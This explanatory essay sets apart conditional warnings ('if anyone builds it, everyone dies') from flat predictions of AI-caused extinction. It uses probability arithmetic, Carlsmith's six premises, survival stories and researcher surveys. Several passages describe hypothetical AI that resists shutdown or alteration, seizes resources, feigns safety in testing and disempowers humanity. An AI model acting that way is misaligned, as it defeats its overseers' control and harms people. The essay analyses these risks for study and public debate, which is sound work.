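# Conditional and unconditional claims that advanced AI will kill everyone

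## The two forms of the warning

Some researchers warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could end human life, and the warning has two forms. Nate Soares, president of a research institute in Berkeley, California, gave one in September 2026, warning that if anyone builds an AI smarter than humans with techniques at all like today's, "the most likely outcome is that everyone on Earth will die". The other, shorter form is that AI will kill us all.

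Soares claims that everyone will die if anyone builds such a machine with current methods. Somebody could believe him and still expect humanity to survive, because she expects governments to stop the work or companies to find other methods in time. A person who says that AI will kill us all is also predicting that somebody will build a machine able to do it and that nobody will step in first.

A *conditional warning*, such as Soares's, is a claim that catastrophe will certainly or probably follow if somebody does a stated thing, called *the condition*. Soares's condition is building smarter-than-human AI with roughly current methods. A *flat prediction*, or unconditional prediction, is a claim, with no condition attached, that catastrophe will happen or has a given probability.

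The form of the warning doesn't depend on how confident the speaker is. The title of Soares's book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is conditional but expresses no doubt about the result. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the AI company Anthropic, was far less certain in September 2026. He put the risk of human extinction from AI over the next ten years at more than 10%, according to Cyprus Mail's *Former Google DeepMind researcher warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* (2026). His estimate is still unconditional, because it covers everything that companies and governments might do in those ten years, including stopping AI development.

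The word "if" also doesn't always make the warning conditional. *Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes* (2026), an interview with Soares in the Brazilian magazine Exame, takes its title from his remark that if he is right, there will be no survivors. That "if" concerns whether his theory is true, which no government can change. The condition was in the question he was answering, which was how people will tell the story of AI if nobody acts in time.

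A doctor who tells a patient, "If you keep smoking, this will kill you," is giving a conditional warning, and the sensible response is to quit. A doctor who tells a patient, "You will die of this," is making an unconditional prediction, and the patient might sensibly ask about pain relief and write a will. The second doctor was wrong if the patient lives to ninety, but if the smoker quits and lives to ninety, the first doctor made no mistake and may have saved his life.

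The smoker's doctor might also hold an unconditional view. She has watched him quit smoking and start again four times, and may privately expect it to kill him. That expectation rests partly on what tobacco does to lungs, which is her area of expertise, and partly on what he will do next month, which his wife can probably predict better. The unconditional claim about AI also combines two kinds of judgment. Whether a superhuman machine would kill everyone is mostly a technical question, but whether anyone will build one with current methods depends on companies, governments and money, where computer scientists have no special expertise.

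In the interview with Exame, Soares asks people to read his title as they would hear the warning "if our bus goes over that cliff, we're going to die". He allows that a tree on the cliff face might catch the bus, but says common sense is to stop the bus before arguing about the exact odds. He also points out that the title begins with "if", and that people do not have to build the AI.

### Superintelligence, alignment and current methods

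*Superintelligence* is AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task. In *Doomsday tech*, an explainer from the news agency AFP published by Prothom Alo, Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, stresses that the fear of extinction concerns such future systems, not present ones. People disagree about how seriously to take companies' talk of building superintelligence. In *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), a podcast of the Carnegie Endowment, Soares said that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI "didn't set out to make chatbots" but to make machines that exceed any human at all mental tasks. Jon Bateman, the host, answered that a larger group of people probably hears such talk as publicity for investors.

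Soares's institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sees no reason for AI progress to stop at the human level. MIRI's *The Problem*, a long statement of its case, argues among other things that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and that giving an AI ten times the computing power sometimes only requires connecting ten times as many chips.

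*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend. MIRI divides the problem into choosing the right goal (outer alignment) and getting any chosen goal into the system at all (inner alignment), and considers inner alignment more basic. In its view, developers do not yet know how to give a system a chosen goal, so they are nowhere near the danger people often picture, in which an AI pursues the goal it was given too literally.

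The warning is based on current methods of building AI. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Jakub Kraus, 2025) describes how engineers make a language model. They arrange billions of numbers into repetitive mathematical structures, called a neural network, then run an optimisation algorithm that adjusts the numbers as it processes trillions of words over some months. The final numbers, or weights, determine how the model behaves. A programmer can read ordinary software line by line, but nobody can look at 500 billion weights and see what behaviour they will produce. Yudkowsky and Soares call such systems "grown, not crafted". Researchers in the young field of interpretability have made some progress in working out what goes on inside the networks, but Kraus still calls modern chatbots fundamentally opaque.

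### Why some researchers accept the conditional and others reject it

The argument for the conditional runs roughly as follows. Companies want systems that can finish long, difficult projects, and such a system has to keep pursuing a result despite obstacles, as a chess program keeps playing to win whatever its opponent tries. Current training does not let the makers choose that result reliably. Natural selection favoured humans who reproduced, yet humans crave junk food and use contraception. Training could likewise leave a machine with aims that matched the intended ones only while the machine was weak. Whatever its aims, the machine would be more likely to achieve them if people could not switch it off or alter it, and if it controlled the resources that people also need. It would therefore come into conflict with people even if it did not hate them. It would win because it would be far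 more capable than they are, and its makers would get no second attempt.

Perhaps Kraus's most important reason for optimism is that people could use AI systems to speed up the work on alignment. Engineers can pause training, test what they have and change it, which nobody could do with evolution, and each generation of systems might help to make the next one safe. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve the problem by itself would already be too dangerous to trust, and that techniques which worked on machines too weak to kill everyone may fail on the first machine that can. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether AI will go abruptly from too weak to kill everyone to strong enough to do it. Kraus finds no clear reason in the book to expect this. Neither does Scott Alexander, a blogger who shares much of the worry. He writes in his Astral Codex Ten review that he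 has argued with Yudkowsky and Soares about this before and still does not understand why they expect an AI to turn dangerous too fast for anyone to notice. Kraus also doubts that a misaligned superintelligence would be sure to win, since intelligence is not the same as power and people could tighten security at AI companies and biological laboratories beforehand.

Some objections sound like denials of the conditional claim but are largely compatible with it. Alexander describes what he calls a reasonable answer to the case for danger, which is that smarter-than-human AI may take years to arrive, more years to spread through the economy, and still more to overcome humans' initial advantages, so the danger could be a century away. He thinks it is hard to get the chance of the full nightmare in the next decade below 5 or 10% with this argument. Even if the argument succeeded, it would show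 only that the catastrophe is distant or that better methods might arrive first, not that building superintelligence with today's methods is safe. Kraus suggests that visible harm along the way, such as job losses or bioterrorism, might push governments to act. That affects whether anyone will build superintelligence with today's methods, so a person can accept it and still agree with Soares's sentence.

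### Who gives the warnings and who disputes them

Yudkowsky founded MIRI, a nonprofit that has worked on the dangers of superintelligence for over two decades and helped to start the field of alignment research. Soares was an engineer at Google and Microsoft before he joined MIRI. Little, Brown published their book on 16 September 2025 with the subtitle *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, in which "would" marks the claim as conditional. The book reached the *New York Times* bestseller list, and reviewers were divided over it. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to halt further progress towards superintelligence, and MIRI's home page calls for a moratorium that countries would coordinate and enforce together. These demands would make little sense if they thought superintelligence was certain to be built.

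Most people who work on AI safety are less certain than MIRI that AI will kill everyone. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that they, himself included, see perhaps a 5, 15 or 30% chance that AI turns against humanity catastrophically. They try to keep companies honest and to understand what happens inside AI systems. According to Alexander, MIRI thinks these efforts are far too weak to avert the danger.

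Some of the alarm comes from people who have worked at the companies building the leading AI systems. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Days later Bilal Chughtai, who had left Google DeepMind in July, wrote that time might be running out. He also thought a safe outcome was possible if the companies stopped racing one another, the Cyprus Mail reports.

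Academic researchers disagree about the risk. In 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and industry figures signed a statement that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics or nuclear war, without giving a probability or a condition. Russell told AFP, in an explainer published in Prothom Alo, that an out-of-control AI could spread new pathogens or talk people into nuclear war. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, said in the same explainer that percentage predictions of doom are "absolutely unscientific" and that people can still manage the situation.

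Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, sees "zero chance" of AI wiping out humanity, according to Exame. His prediction is as unqualified as any made by those who warn of extinction. Other critics object to the warnings without addressing how likely extinction is. Some say that frightening warnings make AI look powerful and worth investing in, at a time when Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing to sell shares to the public. Others say that talk of extinction distracts from job losses and from machines that discriminate against minorities.

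Reporters and editors can drop the condition when they pass a warning on. Soares's essay of September 2026 opens with his "if", but the news site Zeteo printed an editor's note above it about growing concerns that AI could kill all humans in the next decade, without any condition. The note was a reasonably fair summary of what laboratory staff had been saying that week, but it made a different claim from Soares's.

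### P(doom)

*P(doom)* is the informal name for a person's probability of AI catastrophe. People often give it as a bare number, without saying which outcome, period or condition they mean, so numbers get compared that aren't comparable. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" without an aggressive policy response in the near term. Soares told Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic*, that he puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 50%, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity*. In the same interview, he said he did not think extinction was inevitable.

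Soares may be no more hopeful than his own institute, even though his figure is 50% and the institute's is 90%. The 90% assumes that governments fail to act, while the 50% has to allow for the chance that they do act and the chance that nobody builds superintelligence within ten years. Soares has not paid into his retirement account for a decade, and the unconditional figure is the relevant one for that decision because a saver needs to know how likely the catastrophe is overall. Someone deciding whether to support a treaty needs the conditional figure, because it estimates the risk without one.

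Turning a conditional probability of extinction into an unconditional one also requires an estimate of how likely the condition is to come true, and people who agree about the danger of advanced AI can disagree widely about that. Listeners may also miss the "if", or take it as a promise that everyone will be fine as long as nobody builds the AI. Honesty also depends on more than whether the statement is true. A researcher who privately expects companies to go ahead can accurately say "if" and leave her listeners less worried than she is, while one who says "will" claims to know what companies and governments are going to do.

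## How the conditional and the overall probability fit together

Let B be the event that somebody builds superintelligence with current methods before some date, say 2050, and let D be the event that AI has killed everyone by then. P(D) is the *overall probability* of D, which allows for the chance that B doesn't happen. P(D|B), read as "the probability of D given B", is the *conditional probability*, the chance that AI kills everyone by that date if B happens. "Not B" covers all other futures, including those where governments ban the work, the money runs out or engineers switch to better methods.

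In this example, 1,000 futures seem equally likely today. Somebody builds the machine in 400 of them, and everyone dies in 300 of those 400, so P(B) is 40% and P(D|B) is 75%. Nobody builds it in the other 600, but everyone still dies in 12 of them, perhaps because a weaker AI helped a terrorist make a plague, so P(D|not B) is 2%. Everyone dies in 312 of the 1,000 futures, so P(D) is about 31%.

The general rule follows in two steps. In each future where everyone dies, somebody either built the machine or didn't, so

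P(D) = P(D and B) + P(D and not B).

A conditional probability is a share. P(D|B) is the share of the B futures in which everyone dies, or P(D and B) divided by P(B). Multiplying by P(B) gives P(D and B) = P(D|B) × P(B), and the same step works for not B. Putting both results into the first line gives

P(D) = P(D|B) × P(B) + P(D|not B) × P(not B),

where P(not B) is 100% minus P(B). Mathematicians call this the law of total probability. It makes the overall probability a weighted average of the two conditional ones, so it always lies between them.

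### Two people who both say 20%

Suppose that Marta and Tom each put the overall chance of extinction at about 20%. The figures behind their answers, which are invented, look like this:

| | Marta | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that somebody builds it | 20% | 99% |
| Chance that everyone dies if somebody does | 90% | 20% |
| Chance that everyone dies if nobody does | 2% | 2% |
| Overall chance that everyone dies | 19.6% | 19.8% |

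Marta's total is 0.90 × 0.20 + 0.02 × 0.80, and Tom's is 0.20 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.01, so both are about 0.20. Marta thinks the machine would almost certainly kill everyone but expects people to be sensible enough not to build it, while Tom thinks it would probably be safe and will almost certainly be built. An interviewer who asked only for their totals would wrongly conclude that they agree.

They would also react to different news. If talks on an international treaty collapsed and governments began to pay for the work themselves, Marta might raise her chance of building from 20% to 60%, which would take her overall figure to 55%. Tom's estimate would hardly change, because he never expected a treaty. If researchers showed that current training reliably leaves large models with hidden aims, Tom might raise his conditional figure from 20% to 60%, which would take his overall figure to 59%.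 Marta's estimate would hardly change, because she already believed this about training.

A treaty that was certain to work would lower each person's estimate to 2%, so both have the same reason to want one. But they would disagree about whether it was needed, because Marta thinks something will probably stop the builders anyway.

### Why "if" is not the logician's "if"

Elementary logic uses a version of "if" called the material conditional, under which "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. On this reading, "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" and "if anyone builds it, everyone survives" are both true as long as nobody builds it, whatever the AI would have done.

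The material conditional gives an even stranger result with probabilities. A sceptic might think there is only a 5% chance that anyone will build the machine and a 1% chance that it would kill everyone if they did. The material conditional is false only if somebody builds the machine and people survive, which she considers about 5% likely. She would therefore have to call Soares's warning about 95% likely to be true while believing there is a 99% chance that the machine would not kill everyone.

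Conditional probability gives the sensible answer because it covers only the futures in which somebody builds the machine. Her P(D|B) is 1%, so she rejects the warning. People who debate Soares's sentence similarly suppose that somebody has built the machine, then argue about what happens next.

P(D|B) depends partly on the circumstances in which somebody would build the machine. If companies go ahead only after reassuring tests, most of the futures where somebody builds it would be ones where it looked safe, and P(D|B) would be lower than the risk of building one tomorrow. If the most reckless company is the most likely to build it first, P(D|B) could be higher than the risk from a careful builder. A warning to a government is about what building the machine would cause, so the listener should imagine somebody building it in the world as it is, and not only ask what sort of world would have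 built it.

### Carlsmith's six premises

A single figure for P(D|B) can still hide several disagreements, and one way to find them is to break the story into smaller steps. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, did this when he worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He considered AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what power would let them do, and beat the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy or persuasion. He gave each of six premises a probability, on the assumption that all the earlier ones were true:

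1. By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build such systems: 65%.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy: 40%.
4. Some systems that people deploy will seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
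5. This power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity: 40%.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe, meaning roughly that it destroys humanity's long-term potential: 95%.

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. This is an overall probability for 2070. It includes futures in which people survive without any control over what happens to them, so it isn't strictly a probability that everyone dies.

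Carlsmith gave the third premise 40%, partly because he expected ordinary tests to expose many dangerous systems, and partly because he didn't know how often a system would successfully pretend to be safe. On the fourth, he expected smaller accidents to serve as warnings, but he was pessimistic about countries coordinating and expected the less responsible developers to continue anyway. On the fifth, he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is far less severe than humanity losing control of its future.

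If the first two premises are true, the probability is 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 10%, twice Carlsmith's original figure. This is closer to Soares's kind of claim but still differs from it, because the remaining premises include decisions about whether to deploy the systems and how to respond when they misbehave. Granting the third premise too, as MIRI presumably would for current methods, raises the result to about 25%. Most of the remaining gap between Carlsmith's 2021 estimate and MIRI's 90% comes from different views on whether people would notice the trouble and correct it in time.

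In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10%. He gave no new figures for the premises, so it is unclear which of them had changed his mind. But complete certainty about the first two would have raised the product only to 9.9%, so he had probably become more worried about at least one of the later premises. He never put much weight on the exact number. When he tried his lowest and highest plausible figures for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he wrote that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

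### Counting the ways to survive

The same sum can start from the other end. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, begin with a two-premise argument, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that they will destroy humanity if they do. People survive if either premise fails, and the three philosophers describe two ways for each to fail:

- **Technical plateau:** the science proves too hard, and nobody can build such systems.
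- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research.
- **Alignment:** powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** some systems have destructive goals, but people reliably detect them and switch them off.

The two plateaus are ways the condition could fail to come true, so they affect P(B), while alignment and oversight affect P(D|B). Cappelen and colleagues treat the four as slices of Swiss cheese, and humanity dies out only if the holes line up. They estimate the strength of each slice assuming the earlier ones have failed, which matters because the failures are probably correlated. For example, if a race between companies prevented agreement on a ban, engineers would also be likely to rush the safety checks.

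Suppose someone gives each of the four survival stories a 50% chance of coming true if the earlier ones fail. Her probability of doom is then 0.5⁴, or about 6%. To get below 1% with equal chances, she would have to give each story more than 68%. Cappelen and colleagues argue that anyone who wants to rule out a significant risk must be unreasonably confident in these stories, since each faces its own difficulty. A technical plateau would have to occur despite the money and talent now going into AI. A ban needs the whole world to agree, although each country gains by cheating. Alignment has to overcome competition for resources and the conflict that human attempts at control would create. Oversight has to become more reliable without limit as the systems become more powerful.

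A reader can reject Carlsmith's conclusion by finding any one of its six steps implausible. A reader of the survival stories has to say which story will come true and why, and may find that the happy ending is speculative too. Both approaches multiply the chances that a series of things goes wrong, so neither has a mathematical advantage. Their numbers aren't directly comparable, however, because Carlsmith stopped at 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues look ahead a few thousand years, and it is much harder to believe that a technical plateau or a ban would last that long.

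### Do long chains make the answer too low?

People are usually reluctant to give any uncertain claim a probability above, say, 80%. Multiplying three premises at 80% each gives 51%, six give 26% and ten give 11%, so a writer could make almost any danger look unlikely by splitting it into enough premises. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple stage fallacy.

Carlsmith discusses this problem and two related ones. People may fail to imagine properly that the earlier premises are true. His fifth premise, for example, is conditional on AI systems having already done a trillion dollars of damage in a world that had warnings and didn't act on them. Somebody who pictured that world clearly might expect it to handle the next stage badly too, and give the premise much more than 40%. The catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises was false, for example if somebody built a dangerous system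 out of curiosity rather than for profit. Carlsmith therefore regarded the product of his probabilities as a lower bound and said he would add perhaps a percentage point or two. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) decline to use a single multiplication for every scenario, because accidents, deliberate misuse and gradual loss of control depend on different things.

Carlsmith replies that a short argument can leave the same conditions unstated. A person who simply says "20%" has still assumed something about feasibility, incentives and alignment, and some outcomes do require many things to happen. He also rewrote his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. In a version about how people might avoid the catastrophe, the probability of avoiding it came to about 95%. These checks are fairly weak, since he had deliberately kept his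 numbers consistent and admitted that he was used to thinking in six steps. Giving the long and short versions to different groups of people would be a better test.

The safest use of a chain is probably to find where people disagree. Two people may need to discuss the pace of AI progress if they differ on Carlsmith's first premise, or how governments behave in an emergency if they differ on his fifth.

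### What the surveys asked

Most published figures come from people who gave a single number without deriving it from a chain of conditional probabilities. The longest series of these figures comes from a survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. Katja Grace writes in the group's *FAQ* that she led the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents who had published in leading AI venues. One question asked how likely it was that "future AI advances" would end up "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of our species. The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, which was higher because a minority gave very high figures. Other respondents answered a narrower question, which asked how likely humans' inability to control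 advanced AI was to cause the same outcome, and gave a median of 10%. Another group answered the original question with a limit of 100 years and gave a median of 5%.

Extinction through losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Different people answered the different versions of the question, so respondents didn't necessarily contradict themselves. But the wording probably changed what they had in mind, and naming a mechanism may make the outcome easier to imagine. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, also finds that framing a question differently substantially changes the results of expert surveys.

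None of the three wordings told respondents what to assume about laws, treaties or whether anyone would build superintelligence. Marta and Tom would both have answered 20%. The same survey did attach a condition to its questions about dates, asking when machines would outperform people at every task if science continued without disruption. Readers can't treat those dates as an estimate of P(B), because the condition excludes disruptions such as a successful ban.

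The latest survey round appeared in September 2026, but AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site. AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 responses, of which it analysed 1,580. The median for the general question was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. Across the three wordings combined, 51% of respondents put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. Staff at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues AI Impacts used to compile its list.

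The median doubled in a year, which could mean that researchers had come to think advanced AI was more dangerous, or that they had become more confident somebody would build it. Their median date for a 50% chance of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than humans moved from 2047 to 2042. That is some reason to suspect they had become more confident it would be built, although the question had no deadline, so their answers shouldn't depend much on dates.

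The estimates also vary widely. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of respondents in the December 2024 round answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more, and he concludes that the field can't agree on anything. One of his readers replied that some of the optimists surely expect governments to ban or curb the technology. If so, it would be a mistake to cite their low estimates as a reason not to regulate, because they made those estimates expecting regulation.

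The organisers of the AI Impacts survey could add a condition to their question to see how it changes the answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a public event at Harvard where researchers adapted that question and inserted "unimpeded" in brackets. Before the event, the median answer fell between 40% and 60%. Nobody can tell how much of the difference from the 2023 survey came from the new word, because the audience had chosen to attend an event on AI risk, the answers came in ranges, and more than two years of AI progress had passed.

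*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models answered the original question. The models were trained on human writing that discusses these surveys, so their agreement with the surveyed researchers is weak evidence about the danger. Like the researchers, the models were not told what to assume about regulation.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts in late 2025, comes closer to separating the two parts of the formula. The experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk and gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 under a business-as-usual scenario. When they assumed cost-effective precautions instead, only five risks stayed above 10%, according to the trade site IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. A catastrophe meant something like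 a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so these figures don't directly measure the risk of extinction. But they show how much one panel's answers depend on what people do. To get an overall probability from them, somebody would still have to estimate how likely people are to take the precautions.

### Tournaments and conditional questions

The Forecasting Research Institute has compared specialists with superforecasters, people who have a record of accurate forecasts on other subjects. IDM gives the estimate of human extinction from AI this century from the institute's earlier tournament as near 3%. That was the AI specialists' median in 2022, while the superforecasters' median was about 0.4%. Both figures are overall probabilities of extinction by 2100, and they are not current estimates because they date from before or around the release of ChatGPT.

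The institute has also brought worried and sceptical forecasters together to look for the questions that divide them. A question is useful if both sides can settle it fairly soon and the answer would change somebody's mind. The formula from the start of this section works here with a new condition. Suppose a worried forecaster puts the overall probability at 20%, and thinks there is a 25% chance that some company will lose control of a model for a month before 2030. If that event would raise her estimate to 50% and its absence would lower it to 10%, the sum is 0.50 × 0.25 + 0.10 × 0.75, which equals her current 20%. She and a sceptic now know of something to watch for. If her estimate would stay at 20% either way, the question isn't worth asking, however alarming the event sounds.

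The answers to a carefully worded question can still be misreported. The institute asked members of its later expert panel to predict how many of their colleagues would choose a given description of AI in 2030. On average, they expected 23% of panellists to choose the "rapid" scenario. The institute's report first presented this figure as the probability that the scenario would happen, then corrected the wording after criticism, according to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The two figures can differ because a forecaster could expect 23% of her colleagues to pick a scenario that she considers almost impossible.

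The outcome can also differ between questions. In spring 2026 the institute asked about AI causing the deaths of at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*. Such a catastrophe could kill hundreds of millions of people and still leave most of humanity alive, so a person's answer to this question should be at least as high as their answer about extinction by the same date.

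### The many meanings of p(doom)

Individual estimates vary in all these ways at once. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two estimates besides Hubinger's figure of over 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put extinction at about 50% without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams's figure is the highest, but it is conditional. If he thought there was only a 30% chance of no regulation or coordinated slowdown, that scenario would contribute 21 percentage points to his overall estimate, and he might be less pessimistic than Irving.

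Small changes in wording can also move a deadline by years. Hubinger spoke of the next decade, which runs to 2036. The summary above the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) places the same danger within "this decade", which ends in about four years.

Isaac King, in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, argues that people should give up the term because it can mean any of these:

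- the probability that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years;
- the probability that AI kills us within 80 to 200 years;
- the probability that we die soon after somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with roughly human abilities across the board;
- the probability that we die soon after somebody builds superintelligence.

King says there are about ten more meanings. The podcaster Lex Fridman apparently uses the term for the chance that AI ever kills us, and other people include nuclear war and climate change. The first two meanings on King's list are unconditional and have a deadline, while the last two depend on a condition that could be met at any time. One person could consistently give 5%, 40%, 50% and 90% for the four meanings. Somebody who doubts that language models can ever become AGI might give a tiny probability for the next ten years and a very high one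 if superintelligence is built, and so agree with Soares's conditional.

"Doom" is also ambiguous, as a commenter on King's post shows with an imaginary conversation. Alice says her p(doom) is 90%, meaning that AI will probably take power away from humans, though she isn't especially worried that it will kill them. Bob also expects humans to lose power, but he uses "doom" to mean everyone dying, so he says 5% and adds that building AI is worth the risk. Alice concludes that Bob considers a loss of human power only 5% likely, when he actually puts it at 95% and is willing to accept it.

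## What the "if" covers

A conditional warning can be almost as ambiguous as a bare p(doom), because speakers attach different conditions to it. Yudkowsky and Soares have themselves used several, the shortest being "if anyone builds it" in the title of their book. In a sentence from the book that Kraus quotes, they limit the claim to a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI".

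Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined the board of its nonprofit in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", he expects them to lose control of it permanently.

| Condition | Speaker and date | What would follow | What would leave the condition unmet |
|---|---|---|---|
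| "If anyone builds it" | Yudkowsky and Soares, book title, September 2025 | "everyone dies" | Nobody builds superintelligence |
| "anything remotely like current techniques" and "the present understanding of AI" | Yudkowsky and Soares, inside the book, September 2025 | Everyone on Earth "will die" | Nobody builds it, or somebody does with very different methods or a far better understanding |
| "anything remotely like the current techniques" | Soares, September 2026 | Everyone dying is "the most likely outcome" | Nobody builds it, or somebody does with very different methods |
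| "if smarter-than-human AI is developed this decade" | MIRI, August 2025 | "an unprecedented catastrophe" | Nobody builds it until the 2030s |
| "If we don't change course", which for MIRI means no aggressive policy response soon | MIRI's research leadership, August 2025 | Extinction is more than 90% likely | Governments respond aggressively and soon |
| "without more robust alignment" | Christiano, September 2026 | People permanently lose control, and most "could die" | Nobody builds superintelligence, or alignment becomes more robust first |

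Suppose a company builds a superintelligence in 2034, using a new method that lets engineers choose and check its aims, and everybody lives. The book's title, read literally, would be false. The longer sentence inside the book would not be, because the company used a different method and understood what it was building. Christiano's statement would not apply, because alignment had become more robust. If the company had instead used the methods and knowledge of 2025 and everybody still lived, Yudkowsky and Soares would have been wrong on both wordings. MIRI's statement about this decade would not apply in either case.

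MIRI leaves methods out of that statement, presumably because it expects nothing better to be ready in time. In the same text, it would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and said it would be moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away. On that timeline, such AI could easily arrive in the 2030s, after the deadline. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares combined methods, understanding and timing in one answer about building superhuman AI "anytime soon".

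The looser condition, "if we don't change course", depends on how big a change would count. A senator might think a licensing law was a change of course, while MIRI, which wants a halt, might think it made no difference. According to *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. Their answers would show how big a change they mean. One commenter objected that the question doesn't specify who would carry out the policy, and that several policies might be enough together when none would be enough alone. Another pointed out that a policy only lowers the risk, so the question also needs a target level of risk, such as 10% or 1%.

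Christiano's condition has a different problem. If people built superintelligence, they would be tempted to judge whether alignment had been robust enough by whether they had kept control, which would make the warning true by definition. To avoid this, somebody has to set the standard before anyone knows the outcome, for example by agreeing on tests that a system must pass. The condition about methods is easier to check, since an auditor could see roughly how a company had built the system from its training records.

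### The strength of the outcome

A speaker can narrow the condition of a warning without becoming less certain about the outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares do this in their book, where the text sets a much narrower condition than the title but still says everyone "will die". In a September 2026 essay, Soares kept nearly the same condition but was less certain, writing that everyone's death was the most likely result. If somebody built superintelligence with current methods and people survived, the claim in the book would be false, while the one in the essay might still have been a reasonable judgment of the odds.

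Soares then describes a "slightly weaker" view, which he says has become mainstream among AI researchers, that there is at least a 10% chance of extinction "if we rush to build superintelligence". The difference seems more than slight. A researcher who puts the risk at 10% thinks people have a 90% chance of surviving. The condition also differs, because "rush" is about speed and care, while "current techniques" is about the method. That researcher might think a slow and careful company could use the same techniques safely, which Soares would deny.

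Christiano expects people to lose control of a superintelligence if they build it without more robust alignment. He adds that most people could die if that happens, but he gives no probability for those deaths, and the claim is weaker than saying everyone would die. Taking everything into account, he puts the risk at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, and he describes these figures as a rough way of communicating his beliefs, not the output of a model.

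His conditional warning is compatible with his much less alarming 15% if he thinks the condition will probably not come true within three years. Suppose that the 15% refers to losing control, that people would lose control soon after building the machine, and that "I expect" means a probability of at least 50%. The chance that somebody builds superintelligence in that period without more robust alignment could then be at most 30%, by the formula for overall probability. His timescales fit this. He thinks AI systems could take anywhere from several months to several years to automate AI research fully. He writes that the six months after that could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since engineers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He believes this would produce superintelligence.

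### Will anyone build it with current methods?

Perhaps nobody will ever build superintelligence with anything like today's methods. In the LessWrong discussion, the post's author recommended separating a person's overall p(doom) from the risk of building superintelligence "soon under present conditions using present techniques". One commenter replied that engineers will use different techniques by the time they can build it. The commenter argued that the danger depends on whether those later techniques are safe, so a number based on present ones could drastically overstate it. The commenter also expected people to quote the conditional number as if it described where the world is heading.

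The strength of this objection depends on how dangerous the later techniques would be. Suppose somebody will certainly build superintelligence, there is a 10% chance that they use present techniques, and the risk with present techniques is 90%. If the risk with later techniques is only 20%, the overall risk is 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.90, or 27%, and quoting 90% would be badly misleading. If the later techniques have the same flaw and the risk with them is 80%, the overall risk is 81%, and 90% is a fair guide.

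Yudkowsky thinks later techniques would probably have the same flaw. According to a summary of his 2026 conversation with the philosopher Max More on the website Stellar Moments, he said any "black box" approach would lead to much the same problems, whether or not it used Transformers. A black box is a system whose makers can't see how it produces its behaviour. He said engineers would have to "go very white box" and end up with extremely different technology before he would reconsider the chances. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes an equally broad passage from the book, in which Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI's preferences are vanishingly unlikely to match ours "no matter how it was trained".

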